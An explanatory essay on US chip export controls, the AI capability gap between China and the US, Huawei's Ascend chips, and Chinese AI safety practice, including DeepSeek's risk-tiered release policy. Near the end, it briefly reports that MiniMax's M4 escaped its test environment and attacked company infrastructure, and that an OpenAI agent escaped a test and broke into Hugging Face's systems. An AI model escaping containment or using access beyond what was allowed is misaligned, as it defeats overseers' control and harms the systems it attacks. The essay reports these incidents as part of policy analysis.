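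Evaluation methods are only partly separable. A laboratory can explain in general terms how to test whether a model gives consistent answers, or whether it behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Tests of whether a model gives help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are riskier to share because, according to the same paper, the questions and marking scheme may contain sensitive information. One solution is to share the procedure and let each country write its own questions, much as Soviet engineers could design their own locks once they knew the idea.

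Security practice, which protects a developer's models from theft and from misuse by its own staff, looks more like the later permissive action links. General advice, such as requiring two people to approve access to a model, reveals very little. But helping a particular company secure its systems would reveal their weaknesses to the helper, and a Chinese company might suspect a backdoor, as Pakistan did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Ding's article discusses "Permissive Action Links for AI". His argument implies that such controls would be easy to share only if they were simple.

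Incident reports are probably the easiest to share. RAND considers it safer for the United States to discuss incident reporting and risk management with China than to cooperate on technical matters, which might advance Chinese AI. A report can describe what a model did, what harm followed and how the developer responded, without revealing how to train a better model. But developers may have to leave out details that attackers could use, at least until others have fixed the same flaw. If they leave out too much, readers will learn what precautions to take but not why, like the Soviet reactor operators who were given a rule about control rods without the reason for it.

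The law should be less of an obstacle than it was for Loral, because American controls on civilian technology generally exempt published information. A researcher who publishes a test method for everyone therefore takes much less legal risk than one who privately advises a Chinese developer about its own model, which might require a licence. Publication also doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. It works less well for tacit knowledge, which a Chinese developer would still have to acquire through its own experience or contact with people who have it.

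## How far have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI and split it from American AI?

Most estimates put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese chips are further behind, and China has far fewer chips than the United States. The chip controls probably explain a good part of both gaps, but it is hard to say how much, because they began only weeks before ChatGPT's release set off the current race. The two countries' AI industries have begun to separate in hardware and, to a lesser extent, in software, but their models remain closely related.

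### The rules since October 2022

The first rule stopped American companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, or much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. It covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed a chip for China, the H800, that calculated about as fast as its best chip of the time, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department began judging chips mainly by their computing power, which ruled out the H800, and Nvidia replaced it with the much slower H20. In 2024 the department added restrictions on the fast memory that AI chips need.

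In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the trained parameters, or weights, of some models. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also changed its policy on sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, but it let sales resume that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the far more powerful H200 case by case.

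Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that the relaxation could shrink the performance gap between the chips the rules withhold and those they allow from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The best chip China could buy would then be nearly seven times as powerful as before. But they also find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI. If Nvidia kept up that pace and the rule stayed the same, the gap would return to its old size in

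1.43 × log₂(23.6 / 3.54) ≈ 3.9 years.

A government can therefore tighten this kind of embargo simply by leaving it alone.

By 2026 one of the controls' main weaknesses was that Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips outside China or buy them there through intermediaries. The Commerce Department addressed both in a rule filed on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer qualifies as American-owned. They also need one to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance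 (a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles), or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

Nvidia halted its licensed shipments to China the same month. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the company was also warning customers not to rent chips to China, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over an international scandal.

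The US government has also restricted models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The reported reason was the risk of cyber-attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Anthropic's leading models are publicly available again as of December 2026, so the government may have withdrawn the order or issued broad licences.

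### How far behind are Huawei's chips?

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was making several million, and its B200 was about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. Huawei therefore probably added only a few percent of the computing power that Nvidia did.

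Huawei planned to increase production sharply in 2026, when it also introduced the Ascend 950. By Huawei's own specifications, the first version performs a thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, between a fifth and a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's B300. At Nvidia's usual rate of improvement, that puts the chip about three years behind. Huawei can partly make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, but the larger systems use more electricity.

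The chips are also hard to make. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks for the 950 meet the target specification. Some of the rest are defective, and others are too slow or use too much power. Huawei sorts its processors by quality, as Nvidia does, but it also sorts the memory and pairs the weaker memory with the weaker processors. This lets it sell parts it might otherwise throw away. It also means that a simple count of Ascend chips overstates their computing power.

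Commercial results look somewhat better than the specifications. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek announced that each Ascend 950 card in its service could earn 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. 金融界's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码，披露线上运行数据* (2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese financial site, gives 318 yuan for an unnamed competing chip. If that chip is a current Nvidia model, the Ascend does more than a third as much paid work. Running a model depends heavily on memory as well as raw speed, and DeepSeek has tuned its software for the Huawei chip.

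### How much computing power does each country have?

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Most of that is American. A spring 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI computing clusters found about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only 10–20% of the world's total and is now old for such a fast-growing field. It also counted clusters by location, so China's share leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

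Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demands of large AI models double every six to ten months. If Chinese developers always had a fifth as much compute as their American competitors and were otherwise identical, their models would be roughly 14 to 23 months behind, the time it takes for computing demands to double log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 times.

The measured lag is much shorter. One reason may be that national totals are a poor guide to individual training runs, because American companies also need a great deal of compute to serve their customers. Chinese developers also seem to get more from each chip, and they get help that the totals don't include.

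### How far behind are the models?

Epoch AI combines 37 standard tests into a single index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag over that period at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. A newer Epoch AI comparison found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

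The average gap in that comparison was 8 points on the index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points should represent about seven months of progress, not four. Both figures can be right because the frontier rises in steps. Just after an American company releases a much better model, a Chinese model may score far below it and still match the best American model of a few months earlier. The frontier may also have been rising faster than usual in early 2026.

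CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Like Epoch AI, CAISI compares the capabilities of American and Chinese models over time, but it uses its own set of benchmarks, and the eight-month figure is for one model at one moment, while Epoch AI's figures are averages over several months or years. CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out but still behind the American frontier. These estimates can't include models that companies haven't released, so they don't show which country's laboratories are further ahead internally.

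News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a fall from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such percentages mean little unless readers know how quickly scores rise. On Epoch AI's index, the 8-point gap was only about 5% of the leading model's score but represented at least four months of progress.

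The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It compared less well with American models when the British and American governments' AI institutes tested its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a simulated attack on a company's network that took 32 steps. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest American models did so in six or seven. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users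 would not have seen the same difference.

The lag may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, citing export controls and an American crackdown on copying from models.

This evidence doesn't show how much of the American lead comes from the controls and how much from other advantages. There are no comparable measurements from before October 2022 to use as a baseline, just as there was no Soviet computer industry before CoCom. American companies also have more money, with private investment in AI at $285.9 billion according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, so they would probably have led for some time even if China could have bought any chip it wanted.

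### Is there a separate Chinese lineage?

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a leading Chinese developer moving from Nvidia to Huawei. It has used Huawei's Ascend chips mainly to run already trained models. Large-scale use began around the Chinese New Year of 2025, according to *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

The results DeepSeek published in December 2026 are also about running a model. They cover two hours of ordinary use of V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 hardware. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, or word fragments. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the rest of each answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) points out that most of the input was cached, meaning that the system had already processed it. Fresh text would take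 longer. Still, the results show that Huawei's chips can handle a large commercial service, whereas earlier demonstrations showed only that a model would run on them.

Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from its main body of data. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

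China Telecom has since gone further, training a model called Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with Huawei's own MindSpore software, 金融界 reports. The model has 285 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Kimi K3. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). That will be a better test, because V5 will have to compete with the world's best models.

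Chinese software has had to change along with the chips. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) explains that developers had for years tuned most of the software for running large models to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's Ascend chips have a different internal design, so programs written for CUDA do not run on them. Soviet engineers could use IBM's software because they had copied IBM's architecture, whereas Huawei chose its own and had to persuade programmers to write for it.

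DeepSeek has done much of that work. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for several of its programming tools. One of them, TileLang, lets programmers write the most demanding calculations in a form that compilers can translate for different chips. Anyone may use the code DeepSeek released in December, which works on both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's. These tools make it easier to leave Nvidia but would also make it easier to return, so they keep the two systems connected. Shan and Patel nevertheless expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

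Chinese developers have also looked for ways to use less compute. Jin and colleagues find that after October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and towards more efficient ways of adapting and running them. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed record of the text a model has already processed. It also divides its models into many "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them, an idea Google researchers had used in language models in 2017. These designs have not created a separate line of models, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American developers can use them too.

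The turn to open-weight models may be another response to the controls. Jin and colleagues studied how often programmers copied online code projects related to language models to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to chips. They argue that developers who may lose access to foreign technology have more reason to want models they can run and modify themselves.

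The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The increase is one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and new models released at about the same time could explain some of it. Both governments had also encouraged open-source AI before the controls. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release models openly, since a free model can attract users who would otherwise choose a better-known American one.

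### What the two industries still share

Openness has kept the two industries in contact. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese developers use American open models extensively, and that researchers in both countries work with Chinese ones at similar rates. American patents hardly ever mention Chinese models, perhaps because lawyers prefer to leave them out, but papers by researchers at American companies mention them regularly.

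Chinese developers also still use Nvidia chips. They bought some legally, before a rule changed or under licence, and they rent others abroad or get them from smugglers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into chip diversion. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, because the people who move them have reason to hide them. This makes it hard to judge a Chinese company's claim that it built a model with scarce chips.

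Many Chinese developers also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model. Newsroom America cites a Reuters report that China is expanding distillation to work around the chip controls.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese AI capabilities into two parts. One comes from China's own compute, data and talent, and the other from American sources, including smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in Chinese research. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and because American companies could do something about it. If the second part is large, Chinese developers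 may be good at following the frontier but would find it harder to move ahead of it. No published estimate shows how large it is.

### Have the controls worked, or have they sped up self-reliance?

The strongest evidence that the controls work is the shortage of chips at China's best companies. DeepSeek has some of the country's most capable engineers, but Shan and Patel say it "cannot buy the compute it needs". Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for most of the difference in performance between frontier models, so a shortage should hold DeepSeek back. The efficient designs do not refute this, because a company that does more with each chip would do better still with more of them. American developers can also copy its methods and apply them to larger clusters.

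Critics of the controls can point to the partnership between Huawei and DeepSeek. In the earlier cases of technology denial, a domestic industry did best when it had customers for its early, inferior products. The controls have given Huawei such customers. If DeepSeek could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, it would have much less reason to have its engineers make Ascend usable. Huawei, which according to Shan and Patel has no frontier laboratory of its own, gets difficult work to test its chips on and experts to find their faults. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei had also begun to offer Ascend 950 computing to customers overseas.

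But China was working towards technological self-reliance before October 2022. Its five-year plans had already made this a national priority, and Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018. Shan and Patel mention internal as well as external pressure for a fully Chinese system. So the controls did not start the effort, though they probably made private companies take it more seriously. This is consistent with the study of the 2007 American controls, which found that Chinese firms that lost access to American products increased their research.

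The two sides disagree partly about what limits Huawei. If Huawei mainly lacks customers and software, the controls help it by removing its strongest competitor, and selling Nvidia chips to China would slow it down. If the main limit is how many good chips China's factories can make, extra customers can't raise production much, and every Nvidia chip China buys adds to the country's total supply. For now the second view fits the evidence better, because Huawei sells even its weaker parts and DeepSeek still cannot get enough compute. The restrictions on chip-making machines directly limit production, and these machines are more complicated than anything the cotton spinners of Napoleonic France or the engineers behind India's rocket engine had to replace.

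This could change if Chinese factories learn to make enough good chips without foreign machines. DeepSeek and others are already writing the software, so it would be ready by then, and the United States could no longer slow Chinese AI much by withholding Nvidia's products. India needed about 20 years to build its own rocket engine, and the chip controls are only four years old.

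## Do Chinese AI developers follow different safety norms, and did the controls cause it?

Chinese AI developers publish much less about the safety of their models than the leading American developers do, and they let anyone download most of their best models. The chip controls are probably not the main reason. The Chinese government was holding companies responsible for online content well before the controls began in October 2022, and a French company that can buy any chip it wants scores lower on safety practices than its Chinese competitors. But the controls may have contributed indirectly, by encouraging open-weight releases and by making American warnings about AI look like another attempt to hold China back.

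### What Chinese law requires

China's binding rules mostly concern what AI services tell the public. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its generative AI service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries technology news, calls that definition vague. It clearly covers popular chatbots, but it does not cover research that never reaches the Chinese public.

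A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment and lists 31 risks in five categories, including discrimination, infringement of people's rights and content that violates "core socialist values". The company samples questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions from a list of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of those from a list it should answer.

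The government is still developing these tests. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), an institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies in July 2026 to help build a common benchmark, which will also cover 31 risks in five categories. The benchmark's six headings are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None is specifically about weapons or AI escaping human control.

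In some respects these rules are stricter than American ones. The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, credited Chinese companies with stronger accountability on some measures because the law makes them label AI-generated content and report incidents. The law requires less for the most capable models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, cites Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies Chinese AI governance, as saying that China does not require developers of frontier models to attack their own models regularly in search of dangerous behaviour. The system relies mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time.

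### Voluntary frameworks for more dangerous models

Official guidance goes further than the law. In September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in Chinese and English. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that the framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. The regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks the same month, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. But the framework is a policy document, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

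Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, have written a more detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0. The original 2025 version defined "red lines", levels of danger that no developer should cross, and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Developers can release a model as normal if it is below the yellow line. Above that line they should add safeguards and restrict access, and at the red line they should suspend development or deployment.

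The laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models against the framework. It placed none in the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* observes that the researchers worried about much the same dangers as Western researchers and got similar results. So by 2025 Chinese developers had a domestic framework written for them in their own language, but using it was optional.

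### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

For a long time, DeepSeek had no published safety framework. When it released its V3.2 model, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company because outsiders could not tell whether it had done any safety testing on the model, although the model was probably too weak to be dangerous.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on "systemic risk". ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that commentators have described it as China's first such policy written specifically for open-weight models. It covers four risk areas:

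- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological hazards
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves without permission

DeepSeek assesses a model's risk by considering its capabilities, how it tends to behave, what resources it can use and where people deploy it, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). A model that can deceive but shows no inclination to is a different case from one that does deceive. DeepSeek therefore plans three kinds of evaluation, which test what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

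DeepSeek treats its online service and its downloadable model weights as separate releases, each needing its own approval. When people use its website, filters on its servers can block dangerous requests and answers. Those filters don't come with the weights, and DeepSeek can't recall a model that people have downloaded. It will therefore switch the filters off when it tests every model it plans to release openly.

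How much scrutiny a model then gets depends on how it compares with other companies' models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that DeepSeek makes this comparison separately in each risk area, because a model with a mediocre overall score could still be unusually good at hacking.

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
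|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to the red lines, safeguards, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin |

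DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who release it. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability. DeepSeek also promises to state in each future model card, the document that describes a new model, which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model.

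The tiers are based on the sensible principle that releasing a model adds little danger if people can already download a more dangerous one. But they make DeepSeek's caution depend on what its competitors do. If Moonshot released the weights of a model far better at hacking than any other open model, DeepSeek's next model could be almost as good at hacking and still count as L1, which doesn't require a red-line analysis. A series of such releases could raise the accepted level of danger without anyone deciding that the new level was safe.

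Because Chinese models are usually several months behind the best American ones, most of DeepSeek's will probably fall into L1 or L2 under the policy. But if DeepSeek measures the leading closed models through their public services, those models may refuse some of the dangerous test questions and so appear weaker than they are. DeepSeek might then put its own model in a stricter tier than it needs to.

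The red lines have no numerical limits, so the committee must rely on expert judgement. DeepSeek also hasn't committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The policy is too new for anyone to know how the company will apply it, and 刘 notes that it is still unclear whether companies will strictly enforce such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

### How it compares with Anthropic's policy

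Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, bases precautions on what a model can do, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than on how it ranks against other models. A model therefore still counts as dangerous under the policy even if a competitor has already released a more dangerous one. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so it has less need for rules about when to do so.

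In other ways the two policies have similar weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, a criticism that could also apply to DeepSeek's red lines. It also criticises Anthropic for retreating in version 3.0 from its earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, and some of these companies now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do. American companies treat this comparison with competitors as an exception, whereas DeepSeek has built it into its tiers.

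Anthropic's policy is stronger on outside scrutiny because it commits the company to third-party audits, whereas DeepSeek's committee may invite outsiders but doesn't have to. The committee also includes managers and product staff, who might find it hard to block a commercially important release. This is a problem in the United States too. The institute's reviewers recommend that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety group.

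### What companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis has made the most systematic count of what Chinese developers disclose. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises it from a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of those 31 had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, so the remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no matching test result.

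The count covers only published tests, and companies may have tested many more models privately. Some testing gets little publicity. CAICT, a research institute attached to the Chinese government, runs safety tests that companies can sign up for. In July 2025 it reported on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated two high-risk. However, ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. Private tests can still lead a developer to fix a problem, but they don't help users choose a safer model, and other developers learn nothing from them.

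The percentage also depends on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged 95 each in under six years, and many of those must have been small models or variants of earlier ones. Few developers anywhere would write a full safety report for each of these. There appears to be no equivalent count for American companies, whose total would also include many minor releases. A fairer comparison would cover only each company's most capable models. Still, minor releases are unlikely to fully explain why only nine of the 857 had results on time.

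The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies across countries. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the two columns of letter grades are from that edition.

| Company | Country | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
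| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Three American companies are well ahead of everyone else, but among the rest, no country is consistently ahead. Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades than Meta and xAI for current harms, which include performance on safety benchmarks, watermarking and privacy. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on those tests. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from Chinese law, which requires companies to control content but contains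 little about testing for catastrophic risks.

The index is a limited measure of safety. It rewards disclosure, and Z.ai answered its survey but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions that it scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. All three Chinese companies scored lower in the summer of 2026 than six months earlier, but the review panel had changed and the institute had added two indicators, so the smaller declines may not mean much. DeepSeek's F for its safety framework also predates the December policy.

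### Did the chip controls cause the difference?

There is again no useful baseline from before the controls, because the norms that Chinese companies now fail to follow hardly existed anywhere when the controls began. Anthropic published the first version of its policy eleven months later.

The controls could have harmed Chinese safety practice by leaving developers short of compute. A company that can't get enough chips may be reluctant to use them for anything but training and paying customers. But testing a finished model takes much less compute than training it. Publishing the results takes practically none, so scarcity is a poor explanation for why companies that have tested their models don't publish the results. Scarcity is more likely to affect safeguards that run all the time, such as a second model that checks every answer for dangerous content. It could also lead a company to skip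 slow tests before a launch.

The index also gives little support to this explanation. Mistral faces no American chip embargo and came last. xAI, an American company, scored below two of its three Chinese competitors. Z.ai scored highest of the three Chinese companies even though it faces especially strict controls. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, so exporters need a licence to sell it almost any American technology. The index covers too few companies to rule out an effect.

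Resentment is a more plausible cause. According to Thorbecke, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The United States openly uses the chip controls to do that, so the suspicion isn't unreasonable. A Chinese executive who urges caution may seem to be repeating a rival's argument. Leikeji, a Chinese technology outlet, treats American companies' alarming safety findings partly as publicity because, it says, the companies tend to publish them when they launch products. But resentment can't have had an overwhelming effect, because official Chinese documents now contain some of the same warnings.

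Chinese researchers have kept up with Western safety research. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. At one event in China, speakers presented work that built on research by American and British groups, including METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. One large Chinese company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and writes a report on them. Americans seem to pay less attention to Chinese work. According to the same account, no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at a leading Chinese university.

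Chinese developers can therefore learn most of what Western researchers publish. They may still lack tacit knowledge, such as how to find abilities in a model that a simple test misses. The American government's suspicion of technical exchanges with China probably makes this knowledge harder to acquire. It would be difficult to separate the effect of the chip controls from that of general political hostility, which would discourage such exchanges even if China could buy any chip it wanted.

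The controls may have influenced safety norms most by encouraging Chinese developers to release their models' weights. Jin and colleagues found some evidence that American restrictions increased activity around Chinese open models. Open release is the most consequential difference between Chinese practice and that of the leading American companies, because anyone can remove a released model's safeguards and the developer can't recall it. If the controls encouraged open release, they also made it harder to contain a dangerous Chinese model. But the evidence for that link is only suggestive, and open release also has some safety benefits. DeepSeek argues that it lets outsiders inspect models and lets defenders run them on their own computers.

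### Do developers have to feel the risks first?

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested another explanation. Thorbecke, citing Reuters, reports that Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" American companies were debating. Xu said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach a level where they could "also feel the risks", but acknowledged that they needed to strike a balance.

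If Xu is right, Chinese companies should become more cautious as their models become more capable, and there are signs of this. By early December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax had launched M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in MiniMax's own tests the model broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. It also combined several software flaws to escape from its test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences and left some of the capabilities out of the general release. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in the first half of 2026 because of its hacking ability, so MiniMax acted within a year of Anthropic, which is fairly close to the measured lag in capability.

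The lag doesn't explain the shortage of published policies nearly as well. DeepSeek published its framework more than three years after Anthropic's, although Chinese models were only months behind American ones for most of that time. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek's models were clearly better than the ones Anthropic had when it wrote its first policy. Anthropic wrote that policy for dangers its models did not yet pose, and DeepSeek could have done the same.

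Xu also overlooks that developers who are behind can learn from the leader's accidents. Soviet and Finnish engineers made their own reactors safer in response to the American accident at Three Mile Island. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese developers can learn from that incident without speeding up. Xu has a commercial interest too, since Huawei sells the chips that Chinese developers would need to move faster.

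### Politics and commerce at home

The chip controls can't have caused the emphasis on content, because it is older than they are. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation appeared in Chinese rules for online services in 2018, four years before the controls. Regulators extended an existing system to AI that was designed mainly to stop information from threatening social order.

This system also affects what companies do voluntarily. American developers wrote their own safety policies partly because no federal law told them what to do. Chinese companies have a regulator to satisfy and may see little reason to publish promises that go beyond its requirements. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say the Chinese companies' ratings mainly reflect the rules they operate under. The reviewers also describe leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" towards the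 risks of highly advanced AI. That criticism may be fair if the government doesn't require the necessary tests. If it did require them and enforced the results, Chinese companies could be safer than American ones while publishing less.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but mainly wanted to promote innovation for economic growth. It thought Beijing supported a new association for AI safety and development largely to have a role in international discussions. The government also favours open models. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* read a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as strongly in favour of keeping AI open. This makes it harder to attribute open releases to the chip controls, because developers also knew their government would approve.

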